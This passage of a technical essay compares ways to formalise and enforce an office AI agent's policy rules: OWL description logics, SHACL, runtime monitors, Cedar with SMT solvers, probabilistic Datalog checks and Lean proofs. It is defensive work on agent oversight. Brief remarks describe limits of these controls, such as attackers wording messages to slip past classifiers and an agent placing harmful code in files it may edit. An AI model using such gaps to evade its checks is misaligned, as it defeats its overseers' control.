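However, the reasoner can no longer find real conflicts between the two kinds of duty. Suppose another rule forbids the agent to contact the audit team, which must receive its reports. The ban restricts only the ideal alternatives, and the duty to report restricts only the remedial ones, so the reasoner finds no contradiction. To find the conflict, the policy author has to repeat, for the "remedy" role, every primary duty that survives a violation. R5 partly survives, because the agent still must not delete the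 other logs. If the policy also regulates what happens when the agent fails to report, it needs a third role.

A cheaper version returns to classes of actions:

- **R5.** LogDeletion ⊑ Prohibited
- **R6a.** LogDeletion ⊑ ReportDue
- **R6b.** FalseReport ⊑ Prohibited

When someone records a deletion, the reasoner infers that the deletion is prohibited and that a report is due. The ontology stays consistent and in EL. The policy author can still test whether the policy prohibits every possible report, which it might if reports had to go to an outside auditor and always contained personal data.

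With ideal alternatives, if every report requires the agent to read a backup, a duty to report implies a duty to read the backup. ReportDue is only a label, so the policy's author has to add that duty by hand. If the author forgets and another rule prohibits reading backups, the check misses the conflict. This limitation is probably acceptable for a short policy like this one, since the author can list what each remedial duty requires.

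One can also separate the duties by date, so that R5 applies until the deletion and R6a from then on. This works for R6 because the report comes after the deletion, but it fails when the remedial duty concerns the forbidden act itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes James Forrester's 1984 example, in which someone must not kill, but if he does kill, he must do it gently. A policy might similarly forbid an agent to share passwords but require it to encrypt any password it does share. Sharing an encrypted password is still sharing a password, and both duties concern the same moment. In standard deontic logic, such a pair leads to a contradiction as soon as the agent shares a password, even without a counterpart to R6b.

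**Laws as individuals.** Haeusler and Rademaker (2018), in *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes*, propose a more radical change. Following the jurist Hans Kelsen, they argue that a law is not a statement that can be true or false. Their logic, iALC, treats each valid law as an individual and orders the laws by precedence. They construct a situation that satisfies Chisholm's sentences, but they have to reinterpret the conditional duty, because they hold that a law exists only because someone enacted it, and never on condition that something else happens. That is awkward for R6a, which is meant to apply only after a deletion. HermiT and Konclude also can't reason in iALC, because it weakens negation.

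**Rules that a solver may break.** Some researchers instead use *answer set programming*, in which a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy given rules. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids Chisholm's paradox by writing duties as constraints that other rules can preempt. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* uses constraints that the solver may violate for a penalty. A recorded deletion then incurs the penalty for breaking R5, but the solver still looks for the continuation with the lowest total penalty, which is the one with a report.

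## Rules about identity, time, quantities and missing facts

Two rules of the office policy still have no translation. R4 compares two people, and R7 depends on when things happen. R3 has a translation, but it gives a useful answer only if someone has recorded who consented and who did not.

### The same person in two roles

R4 states that whoever requests a payment above 500 euros must not approve it. Without the threshold, one OWL 2 DL axiom is enough:

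Disjoint(requestedBy, approvedBy)

This axiom means that nobody both requests and approves the same payment, but it also applies to a payment of 20 euros. Like the earlier exclusion axiom, it makes the forbidden act impossible instead of prohibited, so the ontology becomes inconsistent once someone records that Dana requested and approved payment 9.

An author might try to limit the axiom to large payments with a derived role. Hirschbrunn and Kazakov (2023), in *Description Logics Go Second-Order*, use such a role to express that pet owners feed their pets. For payments, it takes two axioms:

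LargePayment ⊑ ∃large.Self

large ∘ requestedBy ⊑ largeRequestedBy

The first relates every large payment to itself by a role named "large". The second chains that role with requestedBy, so that largeRequestedBy relates a large payment to its requester. This works for a duty to notify whoever requested a large payment. But for R4, the author would have to declare largeRequestedBy disjoint from approvedBy, and a reasoner may reject that axiom because OWL 2 DL restricts the use of roles built from chains.

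If every payment has at most one requester, the author can do without the chain:

1. otherRequester ⊑ requestedBy
2. Disjoint(otherRequester, approvedBy)
3. Every payment has at most one requestedBy-filler.
4. LargePayment ⊑ Prohibited ⊔ ∃otherRequester.⊤

An "other requester" is a requester who did not approve the payment, and every large payment either has one or is prohibited. Suppose payment 9 is large and Dana both requested and approved it. If it were not prohibited, it would have an "other requester". That person would have to be Dana by axioms 1 and 3, but axiom 2 rules Dana out. The reasoner therefore infers that payment 9 is prohibited, and the ontology stays consistent. This encoding fails if several people can request a payment jointly, because one requester who did not approve it is enough to satisfy axiom 4.

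The encoding uses "or" and counting, so it is not in EL. An author who wants to stay in EL can list the staff, because EL++ allows named individuals in class descriptions. With {dana} for the class whose only member is Dana, the axiom is:

LargePayment ⊓ ∃requestedBy.{dana} ⊓ ∃approvedBy.{dana} ⊑ Prohibited

A company with 200 employees needs 200 of these, and one more for each new employee.

### Why description logics avoid identity

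These encodings are roundabout because a class description covers an object's neighbours one at a time. The description ∃requestedBy.Employee ⊓ ∃approvedBy.Employee fits a payment whether the same employee requested and approved it or two different employees did. When a reasoner builds a situation for this description, it can always introduce two separate employees, then separate managers for each of them, and so on, so the situation branches like a tree. Glimm and Kazakov use this property in a proof in *Role Conjunctions in Expressive Description Logics*. In the logic they consider there, a consistent ontology always has a possible situation shaped like a forest, where the named individuals are roots that can have any relations to each other and the unnamed ones form trees below them.

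Blocking depends on this tree shape, as Glimm and colleagues explain. If axioms could require different branches to meet, a copy of one individual's subtree might not fit under another individual with the same label.

The early system KL-ONE did let authors tie branches together, using *role-value maps* that compare what two chains of roles lead to, as in "payments whose requester and approver belong to the same department". Schmidt-Schauß proved in 1989 that subsumption is undecidable in a language with such comparisons, even if the only other constructors are ⊓ and ∀r.C. Nebel and colleagues recall that people had hoped to find a complete subsumption algorithm for KL-ONE. According to Hirschbrunn and Kazakov, role-value maps make even EL undecidable. They propose an extension of EL that can express some limited forms of these maps in polynomial time.

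A grid shows why role-value maps can make reasoning undecidable. Suppose every cell has a neighbour to its right and one above it, and going right then up always leads to the same cell as going up then right. Each row can then represent a computer's memory at one moment, and the row above it the memory one step later. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a grid is possible could also decide whether any given program runs forever, which no algorithm can do. A company that only wants to compare departments can avoid role-value maps by writing one axiom for each named department.

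R4 does not need chains, since it mentions only a payment and a person. The constructor that fits it best is *role conjunction*. The role r ⊓ s relates two things if both r and s do:

LargePayment ⊓ ∃(requestedBy ⊓ approvedBy).⊤ ⊑ Prohibited

This also works when a payment has several requesters. Nebel and colleagues list role conjunction among the constructors that fit into two-variable first-order logic, which is decidable. But OWL 2 does not have role conjunction, and Glimm and Kazakov prove that adding it without restrictions to SHI, which is ALC with inverse roles, transitive roles and role inclusions, raises the complexity from ExpTime-complete to 2ExpTime-complete.

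Glimm and Kazakov's proof, like Kazakov's proof for chains, has to compare each object in a line of 2ⁿ with the object in the same position in the next line. Transitive roles alone would link it to every object in the next line. Glimm and Kazakov therefore use n roles, one for each binary digit of the position. Each role links two objects only if their positions share that digit, so the conjunction of all n roles links only objects in the same position. The axioms can then describe a computer with exponentially large memory.

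The conjunction in this proof has n roles, whereas R4 needs only two. Glimm and Kazakov note that reasoning stays in ExpTime if conjunctions have a fixed maximum length, and they prove that it also stays in ExpTime for ontologies without inverse roles. Complexity is therefore no reason to exclude R4's short conjunction from a policy language, although OWL doesn't support it.

### Rules that apply only to named individuals

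HermiT accepts one extension of OWL in which R4 is easy to write, the Semantic Web Rule Language:

LargePayment(x) ∧ requestedBy(x, y) ∧ approvedBy(x, y) → Prohibited(x)

Glimm and colleagues note that reasoning with such rules is undecidable in general. HermiT keeps reasoning decidable by applying the rules only to individuals that the ABox names. Rules restricted this way are called *DL-safe*. They work well on a log in which every payment and employee has an entry, but HermiT can miss conclusions if a rule uses transitive roles or roles built from chains.

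They work less well for finding conflicts in advance. Suppose a second policy lets one officer handle emergencies alone:

EmergencyPayment ⊑ LargePayment ⊓ ∃handledBy.Officer

handledBy ⊑ requestedBy

handledBy ⊑ approvedBy

Every emergency payment now breaks R4. The DL-safe rule does not reveal this because it applies only to named individuals, and the officer has no name. The four-axiom encoding does, because it also applies to unnamed individuals and implies EmergencyPayment ⊑ Prohibited. An author who prefers the rule can add a named test payment and a named test officer, but has to think of the case first.

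### Three failures within an hour

R7 requires the agent to stop and ask a human after three failed attempts within an hour. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of temporal reasoning, notes that OWL has no temporal operators. A rule written in OWL therefore can't use "before", "after" or "until".

**Time stamps as data.** A program can do the time arithmetic and give the reasoner the results. For each failed attempt, it creates an individual for the hour beginning with that attempt and links this hour to all the failures in it. One axiom then states that an hour with at least three failures requires a stop. One hour per failure is enough, because any three failures within an hour fall into the hour that begins with the first of them. The program also has to state that the attempts are different from each other, since two names in OWL can refer to the same thing. The reasoner then only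 checks whether an hour has at least three failures, which the program could also do.

Time stamps can also be inexact. Heinzl and Nissl note that a time stamp may show when an event happened or when its record arrived, and that records can be late or missing. They cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% of the clocks were within ten seconds of a reference clock. If two machines' clocks can each be ten seconds off, the order of two events, one on each machine, is certain only when their time stamps differ by more than twenty seconds. Failures on different machines that appear to span 60 minutes and 10 seconds may therefore have happened within an hour. R7 doesn't cover this case, and the cautious choice is to stop.

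**Temporal description logics.** These logics add operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and describe a sequence of situations instead of a single one. The cost depends on where the operators can appear and on which names are *rigid*, meaning that they apply to the same things at every moment. The figures below come from *Temporal Conjunctive Query Answering in the Extended DL-Lite Family* (2020) and *A Cookbook for Temporal Conceptual Data Modelling with Description Logics* (2012):

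| Base logic | Operators apply to | Rigid names | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALC | whole axioms and facts | none | ExpTime-complete |
| ALC | whole axioms and facts | classes | NExpTime-complete |
| ALC | whole axioms and facts | classes and roles | 2ExpTime-complete |
| ALC | classes | no roles | ExpSpace-complete |
| EL | classes | one role | undecidable |

Adding one rigid role and the operator "eventually" makes even EL undecidable, and policies often need rigid roles. For example, if Dana requested a payment on Monday, her request must still be on record when someone approves the payment on Tuesday.

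*Description Logic Knowledge and Action Bases* (2014) lists three ways to make such combinations decidable again. An author can apply the temporal operators only to classes, apply them only to whole axioms and facts, or give up the TBox. Without a TBox, the running time can still exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. The *Cookbook* instead replaces ALC with DL-Lite, which can keep rigid roles and remain decidable. Job titles cause a further problem because "the duty officer" is a different person on each shift. *Non-Rigid Designators in Modal and Temporal Free Description Logics (Extended Version)* (2024) proves that reasoning is undecidable in several temporal logics with such names.

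R7 concerns a single agent, so temporal operators on whole facts could express the order of its attempts, but the usual operators count steps, not minutes. *Metric* temporal logic adds durations. Heinzl and Nissl report that satisfiability in it is ExpSpace-complete when time advances in whole units and undecidable when time is continuous. OWL reasoners such as HermiT and Konclude can't process any of these logics.

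The most practical option for R7 is a **monitor**, a separate program that reads events as they occur and checks them against a temporal formula. It examines only the history that actually happened, whereas a satisfiability check has to consider every possible history. Heinzl and Nissl note that satisfiability is undecidable for first-order temporal logic but that monitors can handle large parts of that logic. If a formula refers only to the past and contains no "every" or "some", the monitor's memory use doesn't grow with the history. One monitor, VeriMon, has a formal proof of correctness, and another, WhyMon, produces a checkable proof for each verdict.

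A monitor for R7 needs to store only the times of the last two failures. When another attempt fails, the monitor compares the current time with the earlier of the two and stops the agent if they are no more than an hour apart.

The monitor can't find conflicts before the agent runs, but the ontology can still find some of them if the author gives the monitor's verdict a name. Let BlockedAttempt be the class of attempts that the agent makes after the monitor has called for a stop and before a human has replied:

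BlockedAttempt ⊑ Prohibited

PaymentRetry ⊑ Permitted

If another rule requires the agent to retry a payment until it succeeds, the overlap test reports that a retry can also be a blocked attempt. The reasoner can detect this without a definition of an hour, but it would miss a conflict between two time limits, such as the one over the care robot's curtains.

### Thresholds, comparisons and totals

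OWL 2 DL can define a large payment as one with an amount above 500. According to Glimm and colleagues, HermiT can check whether such a value lies in a fixed range or on a fixed list, and whether two values differ. For example, if an integer must be at least 13 and less than 15, HermiT can infer that only 13 and 14 are possible, so three different values can't all meet the condition.

HermiT supports every feature of OWL 2, but none of those features can compare the size of two unknown values or add values together. OWL therefore can't express "a refund must not exceed the original payment" or "no supplier may receive more than 2,000 euros a day". Limits on totals also matter for R4. If the agent splits a payment of 900 euros into two of 450, neither is above the threshold, and the reasoner can't add them up.

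EL doesn't allow both "more than 500" and "at most 500", so it is simpler to have a program read the amounts and label each payment. The reasoner then can't infer how the labels are related, but the author can state this in EL with axioms such as Above1000 ⊑ Above500, and ten thresholds need nine of them.

A program can also compute totals and label a refund as excessive. The compliance check then works, but the conflict check loses information. Suppose one rule requires the agent to refund the full price plus ten euros in compensation, and another prohibits excessive refunds. These rules always conflict, but a reasoner can't find the conflict unless someone adds an axiom that such refunds are excessive.

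### When nobody has recorded the answer

Suppose message 17 would send Dana's phone number to a supplier and the records don't show whether Dana has agreed. If R2 is rewritten as "sending out personal data without consent is prohibited", the reasoner concludes neither that the message is prohibited nor that it is permitted. The company would not want the agent to send it.

One remedy is to have the mail program refuse any message that the reasoner can't prove is permitted. This works for R3, which grants permission only if a certain fact is present, but not for R1 if R1 permits every email to a customer. When such an email has an attachment that nobody has classified, R1 still permits it, and R2 doesn't apply because nothing in the ontology states that the attachment contains personal data. The onboarding folder that Wu and Gong described was dangerous for a similar reason. Permissions in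 a safety policy should therefore depend on facts that indicate safety, such as a record that someone has cleared every attachment.

"Every" leads to another difficulty. Under R3, everyone whose data the message contains must have agreed. Even if the records list Dana's phone number as the content of message 17 and show that Dana agreed, the reasoner can't conclude that R3 applies, because the message might contain other data that nobody listed. Someone has to *close* the data by stating that the list is complete:

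(∀contains.{danasNumber})(m17)

A program can add such statements automatically. They use "only", so the ontology is no longer in EL. The program also has to remove outdated statements, because adding a new statement in OWL never removes an earlier conclusion. If the program records today that Dana has not consented and records tomorrow that Dana has, the two records contradict each other.

The Shapes Constraint Language (**SHACL**), a W3C standard from 2017, checks the data as given. Its *shapes* are lists of conditions for entries in a data file, and a validator reports every entry that fails a condition. If a shape requires at least one consent for each export, the validator reports message 17 because it has no consent recorded.

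SHACL can also express all of R4. A payment passes if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- Its amount is at most 500.
- None of its requesters is also one of its approvers.

SHACL applies the condition on the amount to each recorded value, so a payment with no recorded amount passes automatically, even if Dana both requested and approved it. To prevent this, the author has to require every payment to have an amount. SHACL can also compare two values in the same entry, so it can check the refund limit if the entry for a refund includes the original amount.

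W3C does not require SHACL validators to draw the conclusions that an OWL reasoner would. A company can run a reasoner first and validate the result, but some inferred facts will still be missing from the data. From "every invoice contains a customer record", the reasoner infers that a record exists but doesn't create an entry for it, so a validator checking for the record won't find one. SHACL also doesn't compare shapes with each other, so a contradiction between two shapes goes unnoticed until an entry arrives that can't satisfy both.

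**Rules with NOT.** A rule engine can act on the absence of a fact. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Rules*, a working draft from February 2026, includes rules with a NOT condition, which is met when the data contain no match. For example, a rule could prohibit an export that has no recorded consent. If consent is recorded later, the engine no longer derives the prohibition the next time it runs. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Overview* describes the rules as based on Datalog.

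The order of such rules matters. Suppose another rule infers consent from a signed contract. If the engine applied the NOT rule first, it would prohibit exports the customer had agreed to by signing. The draft solves this by sorting the rules into layers by their dependencies. The engine applies the rules in one layer until they produce nothing new, then moves to the next. The draft was far from finished in February, and its definition of negation was still a placeholder.

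Treating unknown facts as false is cautious when a rule requires consent, because unrecorded consent counts as no consent. It is risky when a rule prohibits certain content. For example, a rule that prohibits messages "if they contain personal data" lets through every attachment that nobody has labelled. The policy author has to require an explicit label for every fact whose absence would allow a harmful action.

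The conflict test should keep the open-world assumption because it has to consider every email the agent could send. A check that counts only recorded emails would find no conflict in a policy for an agent that has not sent any. A company therefore needs an OWL reasoner to test the policy before deployment and a closed-world check on each action afterwards.

### Which rules fit which language

| Type of rule | Example | EL | OWL 2 DL | If neither fits |
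|---|---|---|---|---|
| permission or prohibition for a kind of action | R1, R2, R5 | yes | yes | |
| duty that follows a violation, as a class of actions | R6 | yes | yes | |
| exception with a stated condition | R3 | only with a separate class for "no consent" | yes | |
| minimum number | at least two approvers | no | yes | |
| fixed threshold | payments above 500 euros | in one direction at most | yes | |
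| same person in two roles | R4 | one axiom per employee | yes, if each payment has one requester | SHACL or DL-safe rules |
| same result from two chains of roles | requester and approver in one department | one axiom per department | one axiom per department | no complete method exists for the general case |
| comparison of two values | refund no larger than the payment | no | no | SHACL |
| total | daily limit per supplier | no | no | a program that adds up the amounts |
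| order or deadline | R7 | no | no | a monitor |
| refusal when a fact is missing | no record of consent | no | no | SHACL or rules with NOT |

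## How OWL checking compares with solvers, proof assistants and language models

SHACL and monitors fill some of OWL's gaps, but they check actions only as they happen. Other tools can analyse a policy before any action happens, and some handle the amounts, identities and sequences that OWL has trouble with.

| Tool | Input | What a result guarantees | What it cannot express | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
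| OWL reasoner | axioms about classes and roles | if it finishes, a correct answer about what the axioms imply | sequences, totals, comparisons of two values | a missing axiom hides a conflict or causes a false alarm |
| SMT solver with Cedar | permissions, prohibitions and a schema | a correct answer about every possible single request | sequences, duties to act | the schema lacks a distinction that the policy needs |
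| Datalog with probabilities | if–then rules and facts with error rates | an upper limit on the probability of a violation | things that must exist but have no entry in the data | an attacker raises the error rates |
| proof in Lean | a policy with memory and a description of a bad state | no sequence of allowed actions reaches the bad state | whether permitted content is harmful | nobody finds a proof, or nobody thinks of the bad state |
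| language model | prose | nothing | no fixed limit | it misses conflicts and reports false ones |

### SMT solvers and Cedar

Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, the authorisation language that Mondl and colleagues used. AWS also uses Cedar to control AI agents. Its AgentCore service blocks every tool call that no Cedar policy permits.

A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a *principal*, meaning whoever makes the request, on a *resource*. Its conditions can compare people, numbers and text, so R4 takes a single rule:

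```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
when { resource.amount > 500 && principal == resource.requester };
```

This covers every employee, including future ones, without the extra roles the OWL version needed. Cedar allows a request if at least one permission applies and no prohibition does.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that turns such policies into formulas for a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver. SMT extends propositional satisfiability to formulas about numbers, strings, sets and similar data. Suppose an author wants to know whether a new version of a policy allows anything that the old one denied. The formula then states that the new version allows some request that the old version denies. Any solution the solver finds describes such a request, and if the formula has no solution, no such request exists.

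Cedar lets groups contain other groups, but no group may contain itself, directly or through other groups. Stating this rule for all groups requires a universal quantifier, which makes the problem undecidable. Cutler and colleagues state it only for the people, groups and resources that the policy's own expressions refer to. They prove that this is enough for the solver's answers to be exact, and it keeps the problem decidable. In their tests on three example applications, comparing a policy with a rewritten version took 45 to 134 milliseconds.

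*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives machine-checked Lean proofs for five analyses that AWS runs on Cedar policies. The proofs don't cover the solver. A demonstration tool that uses these analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight examples.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example of a mistake that the comparison can catch. In a photo-sharing application, users may view their own photos and anyone's public image files. A developer splits this rule into three, one of which forbids access to private files. Owners can then no longer view their own private photos, so the tool reports that the new version allows less than the original, although the two look equivalent.

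R1 and R2 would not contradict each other in Cedar, since prohibitions always override permissions. The tool's standard check reports a permission only if prohibitions cancel it completely. R1 still allows emails about opening hours, so the tool would not report its overlap with R2. An author who wants to review such overlaps has to write a separate query to check whether any request meets both conditions.

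A Cedar condition can test whether something belongs to a set or group, but it can't search an email's recipients for one who works for a competitor, so the mail program has to check that first. Cedar also has no way to state a duty, so it can't express R6's requirement to report a deletion.

Cedar also judges each request without considering earlier ones. In June 2026, Mondl and colleagues left rules about sequences to future work. In August, InfoQ (2026) reported on Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds conditions about past events. In an example from AWS, an agent may transfer money only to an account whose balance it looked up within the past hour. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, Dogwood accepts all existing Cedar policies and still denies any request that no rule permits.

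### Datalog policies and uncertain facts

A Datalog policy consists of if-then rules that derive new facts from recorded ones. Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent system, builds on Datalog. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego can express more than their own language, Cedar, but point to the mathematical result that no algorithm can always decide whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. So a developer who rewrites a Rego policy can't count on an exact comparison like the one for the photo application.

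Datalog policies are more useful for checking individual actions, as in the work of Palumbo and colleagues, but some of the facts they use come from classifiers that make mistakes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent about to send an outside service a request based on two messages. A classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and the other 0.25. If the policy treats a message as confidential only above 0.5, it allows the request.

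If two messages have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being confidential, the probability that at least one is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59, if they are independent, and 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 if they are never confidential together. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper limit that holds however the facts are related, and their method blocks the action if the limit exceeds a threshold. The exact worst case takes exponentially more computation as the problem grows, so they use a polynomial-size approximation that can overestimate the risk but never underestimates it. The approximation may therefore block harmless actions, but it never allows one that the exact calculation would have blocked.

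The limit is only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate it. To estimate them, an engineer tests each tool and takes the upper end of a confidence interval. For a redaction tool with no failures in 100 trials, the upper end is about 3% at 95% confidence. If an agent uses the tool 20 times, the worst-case probability of at least one failure is about 60%. An engineer who knows that the failures are independent can add that assumption to the calculation, which lowers the figure to about 45%.

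Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers can't influence the failures. They suggest this is justified if the tool receives only trusted input or if its makers have trained it to resist manipulation. Neither condition is easy to establish for an office agent that reads email from strangers, since anyone can word a message to get past a classifier.

OWL has no way to state that a message is 45% likely to be confidential.

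### Lean proofs about policies with memory

Whether an upload is safe can depend on what the agent did earlier. For example, an agent may be free to upload a report until it copies customer data into the report. The policies in *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) track this by labelling each file, and the agent's working memory, with a sensitivity level. Verifying such a policy in advance requires considering every possible sequence of actions, however long.

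The policy's author describes a bad state, such as secret data in the agent's memory. A language model then tries to write a proof in Lean that no sequence of allowed actions leads to it. Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false guarantee. If the policy is faulty, the model looks for a sequence that reaches the bad state. For secret data, the core of the proof is an induction:

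1. At the start, the agent's memory contains no data labelled secret.
2. Only two kinds of action add data to its memory: reading a resource and receiving data from the network.
3. The policy denies both when the data has the label "secret".
4. If the memory contains no such data before an action, it therefore contains none afterwards, and the same holds after any number of actions.

A full proof must also show that secret data keeps its label when the agent copies it. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of a 24-rule policy this way, for every starting state and sequences of any length. Another of these properties is that an agent can't gain administrator privileges after seeing sensitive or untrusted data.

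OWL reasoners can't answer questions like these, and the temporal description logics that might express them are often undecidable. Lean doesn't remove that difficulty. The search may find neither a proof nor a counterexample, and the author knows no more than after an OWL check that ran out of time. With Lean, the author also has to think of each bad state, whereas OWL classification reports every named class that can't have members, including those nobody thought to check.

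Tether can enforce only rules whose violation occurs at a definite moment. A duty to report a deletion "eventually" has no such moment, because the agent could always report it later. Tether also can't stop an agent from putting harmful code into a file it is allowed to edit, since this breaks no rule about where data goes. The state Tether tracks includes no clock or counter, so Tether couldn't express R7.

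### Language models that look for contradictions in prose

Solvers and proof assistants need a policy written in a formal language, but a language model can work on the original documents. *CLASH* (Abdullah As Sami, Youjian Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a two-stage method on collections of organisational rules. One collection had 1,755 clauses, which form about 1.5 million pairs, too many to examine one by one.

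The first stage selects pairs of clauses that might conflict. A model adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and whom it concerns, and also writes an imaginary clause that would contradict the original. The program then searches for real clauses that resemble either the original or the imaginary one, and keeps the 25 closest matches. In this collection, that produced about 31,000 pairs, which a small language model narrowed to 490. In the second stage, a model judges each remaining pair, using the five clauses before and after each clause as context.

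These are the results with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that is no longer current. Precision is the share of reported contradictions that are real, and recall is the share of real contradictions that the method reports.

| Documents | Contradictions | Found | False reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 local-government staff policies | 100 | 76 | 5 | 94% | 76% |
| 43 university staff policies | 50 | 43 | 6 | 88% | 86% |
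| 52 confidentiality agreements | 409 | 333 | 3 | 99% | 81% |

The researchers themselves planted the contradictions in the staff policies. For the agreements, they used an existing dataset in which people had marked clauses that contradict statements from a fixed list. The false reports do not include cases where the method paired a planted clause with an unrelated real one.

Without the surrounding clauses, GPT-5.1 made 29 false reports of contradictions in the local-government policies instead of five, often because the next clause contained an exception. On the same policies, the models found 82–94% of the contradictions within a single document but only 55–59% of those between two documents. The method also compares clauses in pairs, so it can't find a conflict that arises only when three rules are combined, like the one between the rules on a single text message, a full quotation and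 a legal notice.

The method also found five contradictions that nobody had planted. Three were in the university's policies:

- Two policies require different forms for the same discrimination report.
- One regulation denies employees without permanent status the right to file a grievance over dismissal. Another lets them file one when someone has wrongly applied a regulation.
- A regulation allows pay increases only for employees in pay status, but also guarantees people returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases they missed.

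The other two were in the US Defense Department's personnel manual for civilian staff:

- Two volumes set different performance ratings as the condition for a bonus.
- One volume ranks people on a re-employment list above military spouses. Another requires managers to choose the spouse if he or she is among the best-qualified candidates.

The researchers checked each candidate contradiction by hand and confirmed only two of the 30 from the manual. Nobody knows how many contradictions the method missed, because these documents had no list of known ones.

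An OWL reasoner could find the grievance conflict with the overlap test, since one rule prohibits a grievance over a dismissal that misapplied a regulation and the other permits it. But someone would have to translate both rules first, and the manual alone has 2,449 clauses. A company with a large collection of documents could use a language model to decide which passages are worth translating, but it shouldn't treat the model's failure to flag a conflict as evidence that the documents are consistent.

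### The case for OWL and the case against it

OWL's advantages are shared vocabularies, class hierarchies, complete answers and explanations. With a shared vocabulary, the legal department can add home addresses to the definition of personal data once, and the change applies to every policy that uses the term. With a class hierarchy, a rule about transmissions applies to a new kind of message as soon as someone classifies the message as a transmission.

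Cedar's analysis is complete, as OWL reasoning is, so completeness no longer distinguishes OWL. OWL has a small advantage in its explanations. An OWL justification lists the statements that cause a problem, while Cedar's solver produces an example of a request that goes wrong, which helps an author see the problem. However, a program can also get a minimal set of conflicting conditions from Cedar's solver by deleting conditions one at a time.

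A Cedar schema lists types of things and their attributes. It can also group actions, so it can record that emailing is a kind of transmitting. But it has no place for general facts about a company's business, such as the axiom that every customer record is personal data.

OWL also has the advantage of distinguishing unknown facts from false ones. Song (2026) writes in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that treating a missing record or failed lookup as a "no" is a common and damaging failure. For example, an agent might report that there is no outage because it couldn't reach the monitoring system. Song proposes written contracts for agents, with a field for references to an ontology, but presents no controlled experiment.

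The case against OWL is that agent rules are mostly about sequences, amounts and identities. InfoQ gives three examples of rules that development teams want: the agent must get approval before it acts, keep a running total below a limit, and stop contacting outsiders after it has handled confidential data. OWL can't express the order of events in the first and third rules or the running total in the second.

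The best argument for OWL concerns the vocabulary, and the case against it is stronger for the rules themselves. Cedar can express R1 to R5 if the mail program supplies the necessary facts, and it handles R4 much more simply than OWL does. Dogwood's conditions about the past hour are close to what R7 needs. Of the seven rules, only R6, which imposes a duty to report, clearly fits OWL better.

### OWL for the vocabulary and another tool for the rules

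A company could use each language for what it does best. For R2, the work would divide as follows:

1. The ontology states what counts as personal data and who counts as an outsider.
2. The reasoner classifies the content and recipients of each message, and a program passes the results to Cedar as labels.
3. A Cedar rule forbids the message if it has both labels and no consent on record.
4. Dogwood or a monitor applies the rules that depend on earlier events.

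Translating the ontology into Cedar loses some information. Suppose one rule permits the agent to send customer records to an outside auditor and another forbids it to send personal data to any outsider. The ontology classes every customer record as personal data, so the prohibition cancels the permission completely. But Cedar's solver treats "customer record" and "personal data" as unrelated labels. It allows for a customer record that isn't personal data, which the permission would still cover, so it doesn't report the problem.

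To prevent this, a program can add the ontology's class hierarchy to each query as extra conditions. With 60 named classes, this adds at most 3,540 statements of the form "every A is a B". That would be enough for the auditor example, but it leaves out some of the ontology, since the hierarchy contains only relations between named classes.

The nearest evidence for this division of labour comes from *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a system that doesn't use OWL. A language model translates written requirements into Cedar, but a reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves the vocabulary before the model writes any rules. The order matters because every later check uses the same vocabulary. For example, if the vocabulary records only that someone is a "band member", a rule that lets band members download an album applies to members of any band, and no later check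 can detect this.

The reviewer approves the vocabulary, then a formal version of each requirement. The system uses these formal versions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. The model then writes the policy, and Cedar's solver checks it against those limits. If two requirements conflict, the system sends them back for review so that the prohibition doesn't override the other requirement unnoticed.

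Vatsa and colleagues tested the system on 316 requests derived from three sets of real requirements. Its vocabulary could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. When the same model wrote the vocabulary and policy directly, it could express 253 requests and decided 109 correctly. Most of the model's errors were on a medical records system, where its vocabulary was too general to preserve important distinctions.

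The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the vocabulary. In a separate test on 200 cases, both methods received a correct vocabulary, and AutoCedar still produced 178 correct policies, compared with 132 for the other method. Another 19 of AutoCedar's policies passed every check but were wrong because the reviewer had approved incorrect formal requirements.

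These results support settling the vocabulary before writing rules, but a Cedar schema was enough to do this. An ontology adds the most when several policies share definitions or when a rule's effect depends on a long chain of class relations. The office agent has seven rules and a short vocabulary, so its company could start with a Cedar schema and build an ontology once a second policy needs the same terms.
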